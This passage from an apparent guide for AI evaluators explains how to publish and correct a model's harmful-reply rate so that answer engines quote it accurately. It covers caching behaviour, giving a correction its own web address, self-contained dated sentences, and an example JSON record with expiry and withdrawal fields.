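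When correcting a figure, the evaluator should keep the page online at its old address throughout, because answer engines can store a failed page load as well as a page's content. After researchers fixed a test page that had returned an error, Anthropic's tool kept reporting it as broken for as long as they checked, up to about 11 hours. OpenAI's tool fetched the repaired page after about 25 minutes, but 70% of its answers still quoted the error.

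The correction should also have its own web address. All three tools treated an address with an extra item at the end, such as `?x=1`, as a new page and downloaded it. A notice at a new address has no older copy, so the evaluator can send that link to journalists and developers. A reader who suspects that an engine is using an old copy can add an extra item to the original address.

### A sentence that stays true when quoted alone

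The full statement of the Model X result given earlier has a weakness. Its first sentence contains the date, the snapshot and the number of requests, while the 2.0% is in the second. If an engine retrieves only the second sentence, it gets a percentage and a test version, but no model and no date. A safer version puts everything essential in one sentence:

> On 10 March 2026, `model-x-20260202`, tested through its developer's API with default filters, gave harmful replies to 20 of 1,000 requests written to elicit harm (2.0%, test version 1.2), and the evaluator does not present this rate as current after 10 September 2026.

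The first half describes a past event, and the second gives a latest date without implying that the rate will hold until then. The sentence therefore remains true even if a new filter makes the figure out of date in April. It would be false only if the 2.0% was wrong from the start, an error that no wording can prevent.

The sentence leaves out the confidence interval and the absence of a system prompt. These can go in the next sentence, because a summarising model might cut the date from a longer one. In a table, the cell should read "2.0% on 10 March 2026 (v1.2), expires 10 September 2026", because a passage may contain the row without the column headings.

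A matching record for programs, as it would stand after the June review, could look like this:

```json
{
  "statement": "On 10 March 2026, model-x-20260202, used through its developer's API with default filters, gave harmful replies to 20 of 1,000 requests written to elicit harm (2.0%, test version 1.2), and the evaluator does not present this as a current rate after 10 September 2026.",
  "target": "model-x-20260202",
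  "access": "developer's API, default filters, no system prompt",
  "tool_version": "1.2",
  "test_date": "2026-03-10",
  "published": "2026-03-24",
  "harmful_replies": 20,
  "requests": 1000,
  "interval_95_percent": [1.3, 3.1],
  "status": "current on 2026-06-10",
  "expires": "2026-09-10",
  "replaced_by": null
}
```

The status includes its own date because "current" alone would mislead someone who opens a copy in November. The test date is required here but optional in Every Eval Ever. The evaluator should publish the record as a JSON file, which all three tools could read, and link to it from the visible text. If someone found the scoring bug on 24 June, the file would stay at the same address. Its status would change to "withdrawn on 2026-06-24", `replaced_by` would contain the address of the correction, and a new statement would give the corrected 3.5%.
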